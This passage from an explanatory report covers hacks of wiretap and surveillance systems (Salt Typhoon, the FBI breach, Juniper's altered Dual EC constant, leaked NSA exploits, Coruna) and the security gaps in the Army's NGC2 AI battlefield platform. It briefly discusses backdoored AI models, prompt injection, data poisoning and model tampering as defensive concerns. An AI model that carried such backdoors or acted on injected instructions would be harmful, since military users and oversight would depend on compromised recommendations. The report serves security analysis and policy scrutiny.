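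The US government's wording is narrower. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that hackers had stolen customers' call records from multiple telecoms companies and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied certain information "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders". The agencies did not say where the hackers had found this information or mention wiretap interfaces. Klepper (2024) pointed out in *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says* that they did not name any of the victims either.

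Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) goes further, reporting that investigators concluded in 2024 that the group had breached systems that handle lawful intercept requests. It also reports that this let the hackers target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during their election campaign. There is good reason to think the hackers reached wiretap systems, but it is less clear how they used them, because someone with deep access to a phone network can collect call records, and sometimes calls, without touching the wiretap function.

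Little evidence supports the claim that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems. In August 2025, American and allied agencies said that the group had mostly exploited known flaws in routers and similar equipment, for which fixes already existed. Cisco, which makes much of that equipment, found that in most of the cases it investigated the hackers had logged in with stolen passwords. Once inside, they could reach far into a network. The White House official Anne Neuberger said in December 2024 that at one company a single administrator's account had controlled more than 100,000 routers. This evidence suggests that the hackers broke in by other means and then went to the wiretap systems.

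The agencies traced the activity back to at least 2021, roughly three years before the public heard of it. In one network that Cisco examined, the hackers had stayed for more than three years. The discovery seems to have been partly luck. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said her staff first came across the group in federal networks, before they knew who it was, and that this helped investigators find the telecoms campaign.

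In December 2024, US officials counted nine American telecoms companies among the victims. By August 2025, the FBI's count was at least 200 American companies and 80 countries. The FBI's figures cover the whole campaign, much of it outside telecoms, and nobody has published how many victims' wiretap systems the hackers reached.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that a House of Representatives inquiry found three Chinese state-owned firms still had equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States. One firm's network appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. The firm may have helped Salt Typhoon, but internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners don't know what it contains.

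After Salt Typhoon, the FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA, the law that made phone companies build wiretap interfaces, also requires them to secure their networks. According to National Law Review, this duty covers how carriers manage their networks. The telecoms industry objected, and in November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC withdrew the ruling.

### The FBI's own system

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began to investigate abnormal log entries on one of its networks. This time the hackers had targeted the government's end of the wiretap. In a notice sent to Congress in early March and obtained by the Associated Press (2026), the FBI described an unclassified system that held the results of surveillance orders, including pen register and trap and trace records, and personal information about people under investigation.

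The reported parts of the notice did not name the system. The Record's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* reports that sources told CNN the breach centred on the Digital Collection System Network, which connects to the bureau's wiretaps, pen registers and other collection tools. Even if the sources are right, the hackers may not have been able to listen to calls, and no official has said that they could.

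The FBI told Congress that the hackers had used a commercial internet service provider vendor's infrastructure to get around its security controls. The vendor could have been the internet provider itself or one of the provider's suppliers, though the version of the phrase quoted in TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* suggests a supplier. An FBI spokesperson later said that the access came "through a third party". The bureau has not named the company.

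On 23 March senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. White House guidance reserves the label for breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests, and for those that expose a large amount of personal information. The department has not said publicly which applied.

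Accounts of what the hackers took differ. Two people familiar with the case told Nextgov/FCW that the FBI had found that surveillance targets' phone numbers were exposed, and Politico had earlier reported the same. But Bloomberg, which read the Justice Department's notice to Congress, reported that it did not specify which data might have been compromised (story carried in Insurance Journal, *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’*, 2026). The claim about phone numbers is plausible because the system contained them, but it rests on anonymous sources. It is also unclear when the hackers got in, which could have been days or years before 17 February.

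The link to China is only suspected. In March *The Wall Street Journal* reported that investigators believed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government were responsible, though the inquiry was at an early stage (The Standard's *US suspects China in breach of FBI surveillance network* repeats this from Reuters). The notices to Congress did not identify the hackers, and Nextgov/FCW said in April that it could not confirm a definite link.

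This winter's news is only weak evidence for that link. In November the Associated Press' *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026) reported another break-in, and on 4 December *The New York Times* wrote that officials suspected Chinese hackers of breaching CIA and FBI systems with an AI-powered tool called Artex. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) summarises the story. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the FBI system in that report was the crime database, not the surveillance system from February. If China was behind the later attacks, it is somewhat more likely to have been behind the earlier one, but the FBI has many enemies and nobody has published evidence that connects the two.

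### Why spies want the list

In three of the four cases, the hackers reached or probably reached information about whom the government was watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign service has 40 agents in the United States and finds 6 of them on the FBI's list. It can bring those 6 home or feed them false information. It also learns that the other 34 can probably carry on. John Fokker, a former Dutch police investigator, told Nextgov/FCW that the February data could show a spy agency whom to cut ties with or bring back.

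A foreign intelligence service that steals surveillance records can often tell from phone numbers alone which of its agents are being watched, because it already knows their numbers. Pen register data might be unclassified and contain no conversations, yet still reveal a secret investigation. An AI targeting system keeps a similar list of targets, with their locations.

Information about the people who conduct surveillance is also useful to spies. In September 2026, a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for stealing FBI employee data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance*, reported that the data showed which analysts worked on China, Russia or electronic surveillance. The theft is separate from the February breach, but a spy agency with both sets of data could start to match investigators with the people they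 were investigating.

The Greek intruders, by contrast, brought their own list of targets and used Vodafone's network to listen to them. Ericsson's investigators found that list in the switch and could work out who the victims were.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Hackers spent nearly seven months in Vodafone's exchanges, and Salt Typhoon spent about three years in some of its targets. The public doesn't know how long hackers were in Google's or the FBI's systems. These cases probably understate how long an intruder can remain in a wiretap system, because they include only intrusions that somebody discovered.

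Misuse of wiretap systems is also unusually hard to detect. If a thief uses a stolen bank card, the owner sees a strange payment and reports it. CALEA requires wiretaps to be invisible to the person under surveillance, so the victim of an illegal tap sees nothing to report. Few employees are allowed to know about the legal taps either, because investigations are secret. Both precautions are sensible, but they leave fewer people who could spot an intruder.

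That makes logs more important. Of the four cases, only the FBI's was noticed through the organisation's own records of its wiretap system, which contained abnormal log entries. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that Vodafone and Ericsson already had the information to find the Greek taps much earlier. Calls to the prepaid phones would have matched calls to and from the tapped ones. Phone companies routinely ran this kind of analysis, but marketing staff did it to study customers and weren't looking for spies.

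### Other people's networks

Google, Vodafone and the telecoms companies held surveillance powers or records on behalf of somebody else. The FBI held its own, but the hackers got in through a company it used. Dividing responsibility this way makes defence awkward, because a phone company has the logs but may not know which of 5,000 numbers belongs to a Chinese agent, while the FBI knows which number matters but can't see the logs.

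A phone company earns nothing from wiretaps and suffers only part of the harm if a spy reads the list of people being tapped. Fines are supposed to give it more reason to protect that list, but Prevelakis and Spinellis worry that they encourage companies to hide break-ins. They would prefer a system closer to aviation safety, with close outside monitoring of companies and investigators who look for the cause of a failure before looking for someone to punish. That works for airlines partly because crashes are public. A company that finds a hidden tap can delete it and tell nobody, so an aviation-style system would also need a strong duty to report break-ins.

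### Did the legal requirement cause the harm?

In Greece, the built-in wiretap function clearly helped the intruders. Without it, they would have had to write their own software to copy calls and get it working on a live phone network. They were evidently skilled programmers and might have managed this, but it would have taken longer and risked more faults like the one that exposed them.

The requirement explains less about the other three cases. Hackers stole call records that telecoms companies needed for billing. Google kept its list because it obeyed court orders, and the FBI would have had surveillance records under almost any system. If Congress had never passed CALEA, Salt Typhoon could still have broken into the routers, but it would have found less there of interest to Chinese counterintelligence.

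Encryption between the callers themselves would have limited the damage in all the phone networks. Mobile networks encrypt calls on their way to the nearest mast but carry them unprotected through the middle of the network, where a wiretap function copies them. If only the two callers can unscramble a call, neither a spy inside the network nor the police can listen to it. In December 2024, with Salt Typhoon still in some American networks, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use apps with this kind of encryption. It would not have hidden who called whom or protected the lists at Google and the FBI.

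## What happens when someone else finds a secret way in?

Hackers could look for wiretap systems because a public law requires phone companies to have them. A way in that only one agency can use ought to be safer. American intelligence officials call this idea "nobody but us", or NOBUS. An agency that follows it may leave a weakness in place, or even create one, if it is confident that no one else can use it.

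### The case for "nobody but us"

Spy agencies could once attack an enemy's codes without weakening their own, because each side had its own equipment. That changed as friendly and hostile countries came to use much the same technology, according to a summary of an essay by the security scholar Ben Buchanan published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. If the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, which will fix the flaw for everyone, including foreign armies. Or it can keep quiet and use the flaw, which leaves American hospitals and banks exposed too. The agency avoids this dilemma if it keeps secret only the flaws that others can't use.

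Some weaknesses can be kept almost exclusive to whoever holds them. Aitel (2014), in *Nobody but us*, a message to a security mailing list, listed seven ways to keep access exclusive, starting with backdoors that open only with a secret key. A rival who discovers such a backdoor still can't use it without the key. An ordinary flaw is much less safe because it stays exclusive only until someone else finds or steals it.

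Critics of the idea cite the times it has failed. An essay on Lawfare, a website about national-security law, replies that these cases show only that particular attempts were flawed, and that what matters is how long an agency can keep a given way in to itself. This is a good reply, because two years inside an enemy's missile command might be worth the risk even if a rival finds the same flaw in the third year. Failures are also more likely than successes to become public, so the known cases probably make the record look worse than it is.

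The number of flaws involved may be small. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 that the NSA was keeping only dozens to itself, though he had just "moderate confidence" in the figure (Fortune, 2016). Even dozens are hard to keep secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 50 flaws and that each has a 5 percent chance per year of becoming known to someone else. Each flaw would stay exclusive for about 20 years on average, but the chance that someone else would learn of at least one in any given year would be about 92 percent.

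### Juniper's changed lock

The American company Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which guard the edge of a network and encrypt connections between offices. Its customers included the US government. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in the firewalls' software that could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt those connections.

Juniper said little more, so Checkoway, Maskiewicz and other academics and security researchers took apart dozens of versions of the software. They published the results in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and again in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

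Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2008 Juniper began producing them with Dual EC, a generator that the NSA had designed. The generator contains a fixed public number, and whoever chose that number could also hold a matching secret number that lets them predict the generator's output. Two Microsoft cryptographers had pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 *The New York Times*, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately built in the weakness.

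Juniper used its own public number instead of the standard one and has never explained how it produced that number, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone held the key. Matthew Green, a member of the research team, called the generator only "potentially backdoored" on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015).

In 2012 someone who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced the public number with another, presumably one whose key they held. Juniper sent the changed software to customers in official releases for more than three years. Nobody has publicly proved who made the change or shown which connections the intruder read, so the harm is unknown.

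As far as anyone knows, the original key stayed secret. The intruder did not need to steal it or work it out, because changing a few constants was enough to make the mechanism work with a different key. Checkoway and colleagues note that adding a decryption mechanism to a program without one would generally require large, conspicuous changes. At Juniper, as at Vodafone Greece, the mechanism was already there. The generator's output looked just as random after the change as before.

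Nobody has shown that the Juniper weakness was an American backdoor, but the case weakens the NOBUS argument that a secret key is enough to make a backdoor exclusive. The key's owner also has to keep everyone else from altering the software that accepts it, and in this case the software belonged to Juniper.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools containing fifteen exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, judged that they "almost certainly" belonged to the NSA. Several appeared to use flaws unknown to the makers of the affected products, which included security equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. How the group got the tools is still not publicly known.

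The most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

In May 2017 North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded money to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Auditors estimated that the health service in England cancelled around 19,000 appointments because of it. In June Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that destroyed data and spread at first through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and many other firms. A White House assessment put the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

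American prosecutors have charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and six Russian officers over NotPetya. None of them has stood trial, so the attributions rest on evidence from governments and security companies.

It is harder to say how much of the damage was the NSA's fault. Anyone who had installed Microsoft's fix was safe from EternalBlue. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it would have done some harm without the leak. But if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it much sooner, and far fewer computers would have been vulnerable by 2017. The leak also gave the hackers a finished tool, which saved them the work of building one themselves.

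The NSA also lost a lot. In *NSA Morale* (Schneier on Security, 2018), Bruce Schneier argued that the Shadow Brokers had damaged the agency's morale and operations much more than Snowden had, and that recovery would take most of a decade. That is an outsider's opinion, but a published exploit does stop working against anyone who installs the fix.

### The manager who sold exploits

The Peter Williams case shows much more clearly how such tools change hands, because Williams confessed. He is an Australian who once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency and later became general manager of Trenchant. Trenchant is part of the American defence contractor L3Harris and makes hacking tools for the United States and a few of its allies.

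In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. He admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Williams also accepted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

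Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, and Williams carried it out on a portable hard drive. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), based on court documents, reports that Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company put Williams in charge of an internal investigation, which found no break-in but did find that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant fired one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while this person took the blame. In June 2025, while the FBI was also investigating, Williams sold another tool for a promised $500,000.

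The court record contains less about who used the tools next. Williams told the FBI that he had recognised code he wrote being used by a South Korean broker, so at least one tool had spread beyond the original buyer. The Treasury, not the court, identified that buyer as Operation Zero, a Russian company, when it imposed sanctions in February. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026), the Treasury said the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Operation Zero claims to sell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, according to the security newsletter writer Uren (2025). Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that they were unclassified commercial products and that nothing proved Williams knew or intended that the Russian government would get them. No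 victim of these eight tools has been publicly identified.

### Coruna

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described an iPhone hacking kit of 23 exploits that had reached at least three users. Google first saw parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using them against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian spy group placed the kit on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, but suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits.

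The evidence that Coruna began as an American tool is fairly good, though all of it comes from companies and journalists. The programmers' notes inside it are in native-level English. iVerify, a phone-security company, says in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) that the United States built the kit. Its co-founder Rocky Cole was more careful in a webinar, calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, concluded that the author of some of Coruna's exploits also wrote exploits for Triangulation, an earlier iPhone spying campaign that Russian officials blamed on the NSA. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees say that Trenchant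 built at least part of Coruna.

The court documents do not identify the eight components in the Williams case, and no prosecutor has publicly linked them to Coruna. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays speculation that Williams sold Coruna to the Russians, and the dates and the company fit that theory. If it is right, it might explain how Russian spies got the kit, but not how Chinese-speaking criminals did.

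The Coruna kit has kept spreading. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to an operation that used Coruna and related kits between May and November 2026 and targeted people in over 47 countries. These figures measure the campaign's size, not the number of infected phones. Coruna works only on iPhone software from before 2024, so its victims are people who have old phones or haven't installed updates. In December, WhatsApp said it would require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026).

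### Access that works for anyone

A secret way into a system works for anyone who knows how to use it. EternalBlue worked as well for North Korea as it had for the NSA. A backdoor that requires a key is a little safer, but it also works for anyone who steals the key.

An ordinary login is meant to identify a person, and the system's owner can close that person's account. A spy agency generally can't build such a check into its secret way in, because the weakness lies in someone else's product and a record of each visit would expose the operation. It also can't take back an exploit that someone has copied. The only remedy is for the product's maker to fix the flaw and for everyone to install the fix, which also ends the agency's own access. The agency may not even know that someone else has the same way in. Trenchant learned of its loss more than two years after Williams first contacted the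 Russian broker.

Any large platform has some powerful ways in that bypass its normal protections. A military doesn't want to leave secret flaws in its own targeting platform, but these routes raise the same question of who else could use them.

Maintenance access lets engineers from a supplier or cloud host examine and repair the system. They often need to see more than any single user can, since a fault may lie anywhere. An update channel carries new software to every computer on the platform. The Juniper intruder's change reached customers' firewalls through the company's official releases. AI models also arrive as updates, so a supplier that can't reach a model after delivery still shapes the next version.

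Emergency overrides are probably the hardest to protect. Administrators usually keep an account that still works when the normal login system fails, and a platform might also let a commander skip an approval step when the approver is out of contact. An army may want to disable captured tablets remotely, but an enemy who controlled that function could switch off tablets its opponent was still using, perhaps on the morning of an attack.

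The military knows these features exist and can put checks on them, which makes them safer than a hoarded exploit in one important respect. Three common checks would each have made some of the break-ins described above harder.

A hardware key is a small device that a person must have to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. It would have hindered the Salt Typhoon hackers who entered phone networks with stolen passwords. Logs record who did what, and the FBI learned of intruders in its own systems from them. Short-lived access expires after a task. If an engineer needs ten hours of access a month, a temporary account can be open for only those hours, while a permanent one is open for about 730. The temporary account cuts the time in which a thief could use it by almost 99 percent.

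Together these measures deal well with an outsider who has stolen someone's login. They do much less to stop someone like Williams, who had good reason to handle the code and would have passed every check. A log might have recorded the copying, but Williams, who stole the code, was also overseeing the leak investigation. A military can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and by giving the logs to investigators who don't report to anyone they may have to investigate. But two people can still conspire, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

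Checks also fail if an intruder can change the software that enforces them, as happened at Juniper. Time limits on access don't recover files that someone copied before the access expired. An emergency override has to work when the ordinary checks are down, so it can't depend on the same login servers as everything else. But that independence means anyone who steals the override can bypass the hardware keys and the time limits.

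## How well protected are these systems, on the public evidence?

In September 2025, an early version of the US Army's new battlefield platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), did not log what its users did or limit what they could open. NGC2 combines data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and runs AI tools on it for commanders. These gaps are publicly known only because a reporter obtained an internal memo. Nobody has published anything comparable about the Maven Smart System (MSS), so NGC2 gives the best public view of how such a platform looks to the people who have to secure it.

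### An internal warning about NGC2

In a memo signed on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the prototype battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access" to it (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. He was also the prototype's authorizing official, who formally decides whether the Army can accept a system's security risks.

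Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or duties. A soldier whose job was ordering spare parts could in principle have read secret intelligence, and without logs nobody could have found out afterwards. The platform also ran applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed.

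These gaps make each other worse. An intruder might have got into NGC2 through a flawed application or with a stolen password. Strict access control would have limited the password to what its owner needed for work, but without it the password would have opened everything. Abnormal log entries alerted the FBI to its intruders in 2026, but NGC2's defenders would have had no record of users' actions to examine.

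Chiulli did not report that anyone had broken in. The counts of flaws may also overstate the danger, since automated scanners flag many that turn out to be harmless or out of an attacker's reach. But the missing logs and access limits were basic omissions. Chiulli blamed them partly on "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril, which led the work, had boasted of having a prototype running in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract.

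Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true and still leave many of the memo's concerns unanswered, because Chiulli was judging the whole system, including other companies' applications. Palantir also had a financial reason to answer firmly, since its shares fell 7.5 percent on the day of the Reuters story.

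Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, responded in a written statement carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Garciga described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing vulnerabilities. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, took this to mean that the problems were over. But four weeks after the memo, Garciga told Stone that the vendors had fixed many of the issues within weeks or days, and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities.

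Garciga has a point about the process. A security review should produce blunt memos, and it is much better to find such gaps in a prototype than in a war. The timing is plausible for some of the fixes, since a team can switch on logging or restrict accounts in days. Working through more than 600 flagged flaws in three applications would normally take longer, though the Army may have removed the applications instead. The Army has not published what it fixed or how.

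### NGC2 in 2026

By July 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The Army had invited a few reporters to Project Convergence, a 10-day exercise with about 10,000 soldiers at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. Joe Welch, who leads the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers can use it. Scanning continues afterwards, and the Army says it has turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements.

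During testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour by an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division described the incident to Axios, but the published account does not include what the investigators found. The application may have had an ordinary bug. Even so, the incident shows that the system monitors what applications do, which is an improvement on the platform Chiulli described.

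It is weaker evidence for the other fixes. Watching applications is different from recording which files each soldier opens, and neither limits what a soldier can open. On access, the officials said that soldiers now log in once and other security controls run in the background. An earlier version made them type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. The change is sensible, because people who find a password unbearable tend to write it on the tablet. But soldiers can lose tablets, as Ukrainian troops did, and if a lost tablet is still logged in, the background controls have to keep the enemy out.

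DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days at the exercise, describes overheating hardware and fairly frequent connectivity problems. A disconnected tablet cannot receive security fixes. Unless its designers planned for lost connections, it also cannot detect that an administrator has closed its user's account.

The Army now also relies more on one company's software. Until June 2026, two divisions were testing separate versions of NGC2, one from Anduril and one from Lockheed Martin. The Army then chose Anduril's Lattice software as the common base for both, as DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reported. A single base is easier to scan and repair than two, but a serious flaw in Lattice would reach every unit that uses NGC2.

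The Army said after the exercise that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force, starting with the headquarters of I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific. It has requested about $4 billion for the programme in fiscal 2027. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, argues that the biggest risk to national security is moving too slowly. Soldiers do die when their side is slower to find and hit targets. But Chiulli thought this kind of pressure to move fast had put untested software on the platform.

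No published outside test confirms the fixes. Army officials supplied all the security claims from Fort Irwin, and the reporters there watched soldiers use the system, which is little evidence of how well it would resist hackers. Army Cyber Command has provided the closest thing to an independent check, running cyber-defence assessments alongside the NGC2 tests for a year. It is separate from the team that buys the system, but it is part of the Army, which has not released the findings.

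### Independent tests

Past weapons programmes give reason to want a second opinion on how well these systems are protected. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers routinely discovered mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Programme officials told the GAO they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. In one programme, testers found that developers had corrected only one of 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment.

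That last finding is directly relevant to NGC2, because it shows that a second test can contradict an assurance that a problem has been dealt with. The GAO's findings are old, though, and the Pentagon has taken cybersecurity more seriously since.

The Pentagon's independent testers work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Their reports describe slow improvement from a poor start. For fiscal 2018, DOT&E wrote that red teams were finding it harder to break into networks and stay there, but that defences were probably not improving faster than the attackers. Four years later, it judged that years of its assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. The latest review, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), again reports that red teams are finding access harder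 to gain and keep. It adds that the teams need more resources, so their own limits, as well as better defences, may explain the difficulty.

That year, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning able to keep working under attack. It rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, with the shortfalls mainly in cybersecurity. The share rated survivable rose from 30 percent over the previous nine years to 50 percent, but the sample is small and the increase could be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would be rated survivable about one time in eight.

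DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on NGC2 or MSS. Timing may partly explain this, since the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after Chiulli's memo and before MSS became a programme of record. DOT&E can oversee programmes that are very expensive, interest Congress or provide a critical capability in war, and both platforms seem to qualify. The fiscal 2026 report, which should appear early next year, is the first that could cover the period in which NGC2 grew to 40 applications and MSS was used in war.

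Some related systems have had independent tests. The closest to MSS is the Joint Fires Network, a companion system that shares its budget request. DOT&E's cyber assessors examined it six times in fiscal 2025, identified potential vulnerabilities and helped the developers fix problems early. In fiscal 2024, testers attacked the Army's older command-post software, which gives staff a shared map and messaging tools. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* rated it survivable against cyberattack when trained Army cyber defenders protected it with the right tools. NGC2, which the Army wants to use in place of its older command systems, has no such published rating. DOT&E said it had too little data to judge whether Cyber Command's own systems for operating in cyberspace would survive an attack.

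DOT&E has found that reliance on the cloud has let units concentrate the cyber risks of several missions on the same infrastructure, which is the drawback of merged platforms. It also recommended cyber tests of the "software factories" that produce military programs and of their supply chains, since the SolarWinds hackers struck through a software supply chain.

Testing of the AI itself is at an earlier stage. DOT&E spent fiscal 2025 developing methods for it. It held three working groups with the armed services, researchers and contractors, and its staff joined an event that pitted AI attack tools against AI defence tools. It also reported that its cyber test teams need more expertise in several subjects, including AI and machine learning. So an independent tester could probably determine today whether a stolen password gives access to too much of NGC2, but would find it much harder to determine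 whether a model on the platform contains a backdoor.

The testers are also short of people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half. According to the annual report, DOT&E could not observe one cyber assessment, of the Pentagon's cloud office software, because of staff shortages. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* argues that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technology that they profit from, and it names Palantir and Anduril as fast-growing companies in this market. Companies have to be involved because they know their products best, but Palantir's statement that no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform would have been more credible coming from DOT&E.

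Secrecy limits what the public can learn from this evidence. DOT&E classifies its detailed cyber results, with good reason, since a list of unfixed flaws in a targeting system would help an enemy attack it. It could still publish whether and when a system had been independently tested, and whether the worst flaws remained when it was retested. That information is not public for MSS.

### What the rules require

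Pentagon rules require cyber testing of all the department's systems and services, including prototypes meant for later use on its networks, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Being new therefore did not exempt NGC2. The rules do not require anyone to publish the results.

The best-known rule about AI in war is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires the armed services to test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. It lists enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure. But the directive covers weapons, whereas MSS proposes a target and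 a person decides whether to strike it. Most of the directive therefore probably does not apply to MSS, even though tampering with its recommendations could kill the same people as tampering with a missile.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must cover threats including tampering with models, prompt injection, theft of models by extraction and attacks through suppliers. Another provision orders a security framework for companies that develop or host AI for the department, covering risks such as data poisoning and disloyal staff. The threats named in the two provisions include most of the weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. The law leaves the Pentagon to write the standards and decide who has met them, so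 its effect depends on how strict those standards are and who checks.

The version of the bill that The Washington Times (2025) described that month also set conditions on NGC2 itself. The Army could not spend half of the programme's money until Driscoll had reported on its funding plans, and it would have to show that the system's encryption met the NSA's standard for high assurance. Good encryption stops an enemy from reading radio traffic, the way insurgents in Iraq did with the Predator video. It would not have fixed any of the problems in Chiulli's memo, because a user with too much access sees the data after the system has decrypted it.

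The NSA and allied agencies also published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024, for organisations that run AI models made by others. It advises them to check that nobody has altered a model before they use it, guard the model's file closely, give each user only the access they need, and log what the system receives and produces. A companion paper from May 2025, *AI Data Security*, covers poisoned training data and advises organisations to track where their data came from. An NGC2 team that had followed the 2024 paper would have avoided the main failings in the memo, but the paper is only guidance, so a programme in a hurry can put off following it.

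### What a separate network protects

The most sensitive military AI systems are not connected to the internet. The Pentagon runs separate networks for secret and top-secret work, and this separation is probably the systems' strongest protection. A hacker abroad can't try stolen passwords on a computer with no outside connection, and spyware like the Orion backdoor could not contact its operators from one.

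Disconnecting a network from the internet doesn't stop malware that people carry in. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread through both classified and unclassified networks. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency in *Defending a New Domain*. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. It probably also travelled on removable drives, and it could sabotage the centrifuges without contacting anyone outside the plant.

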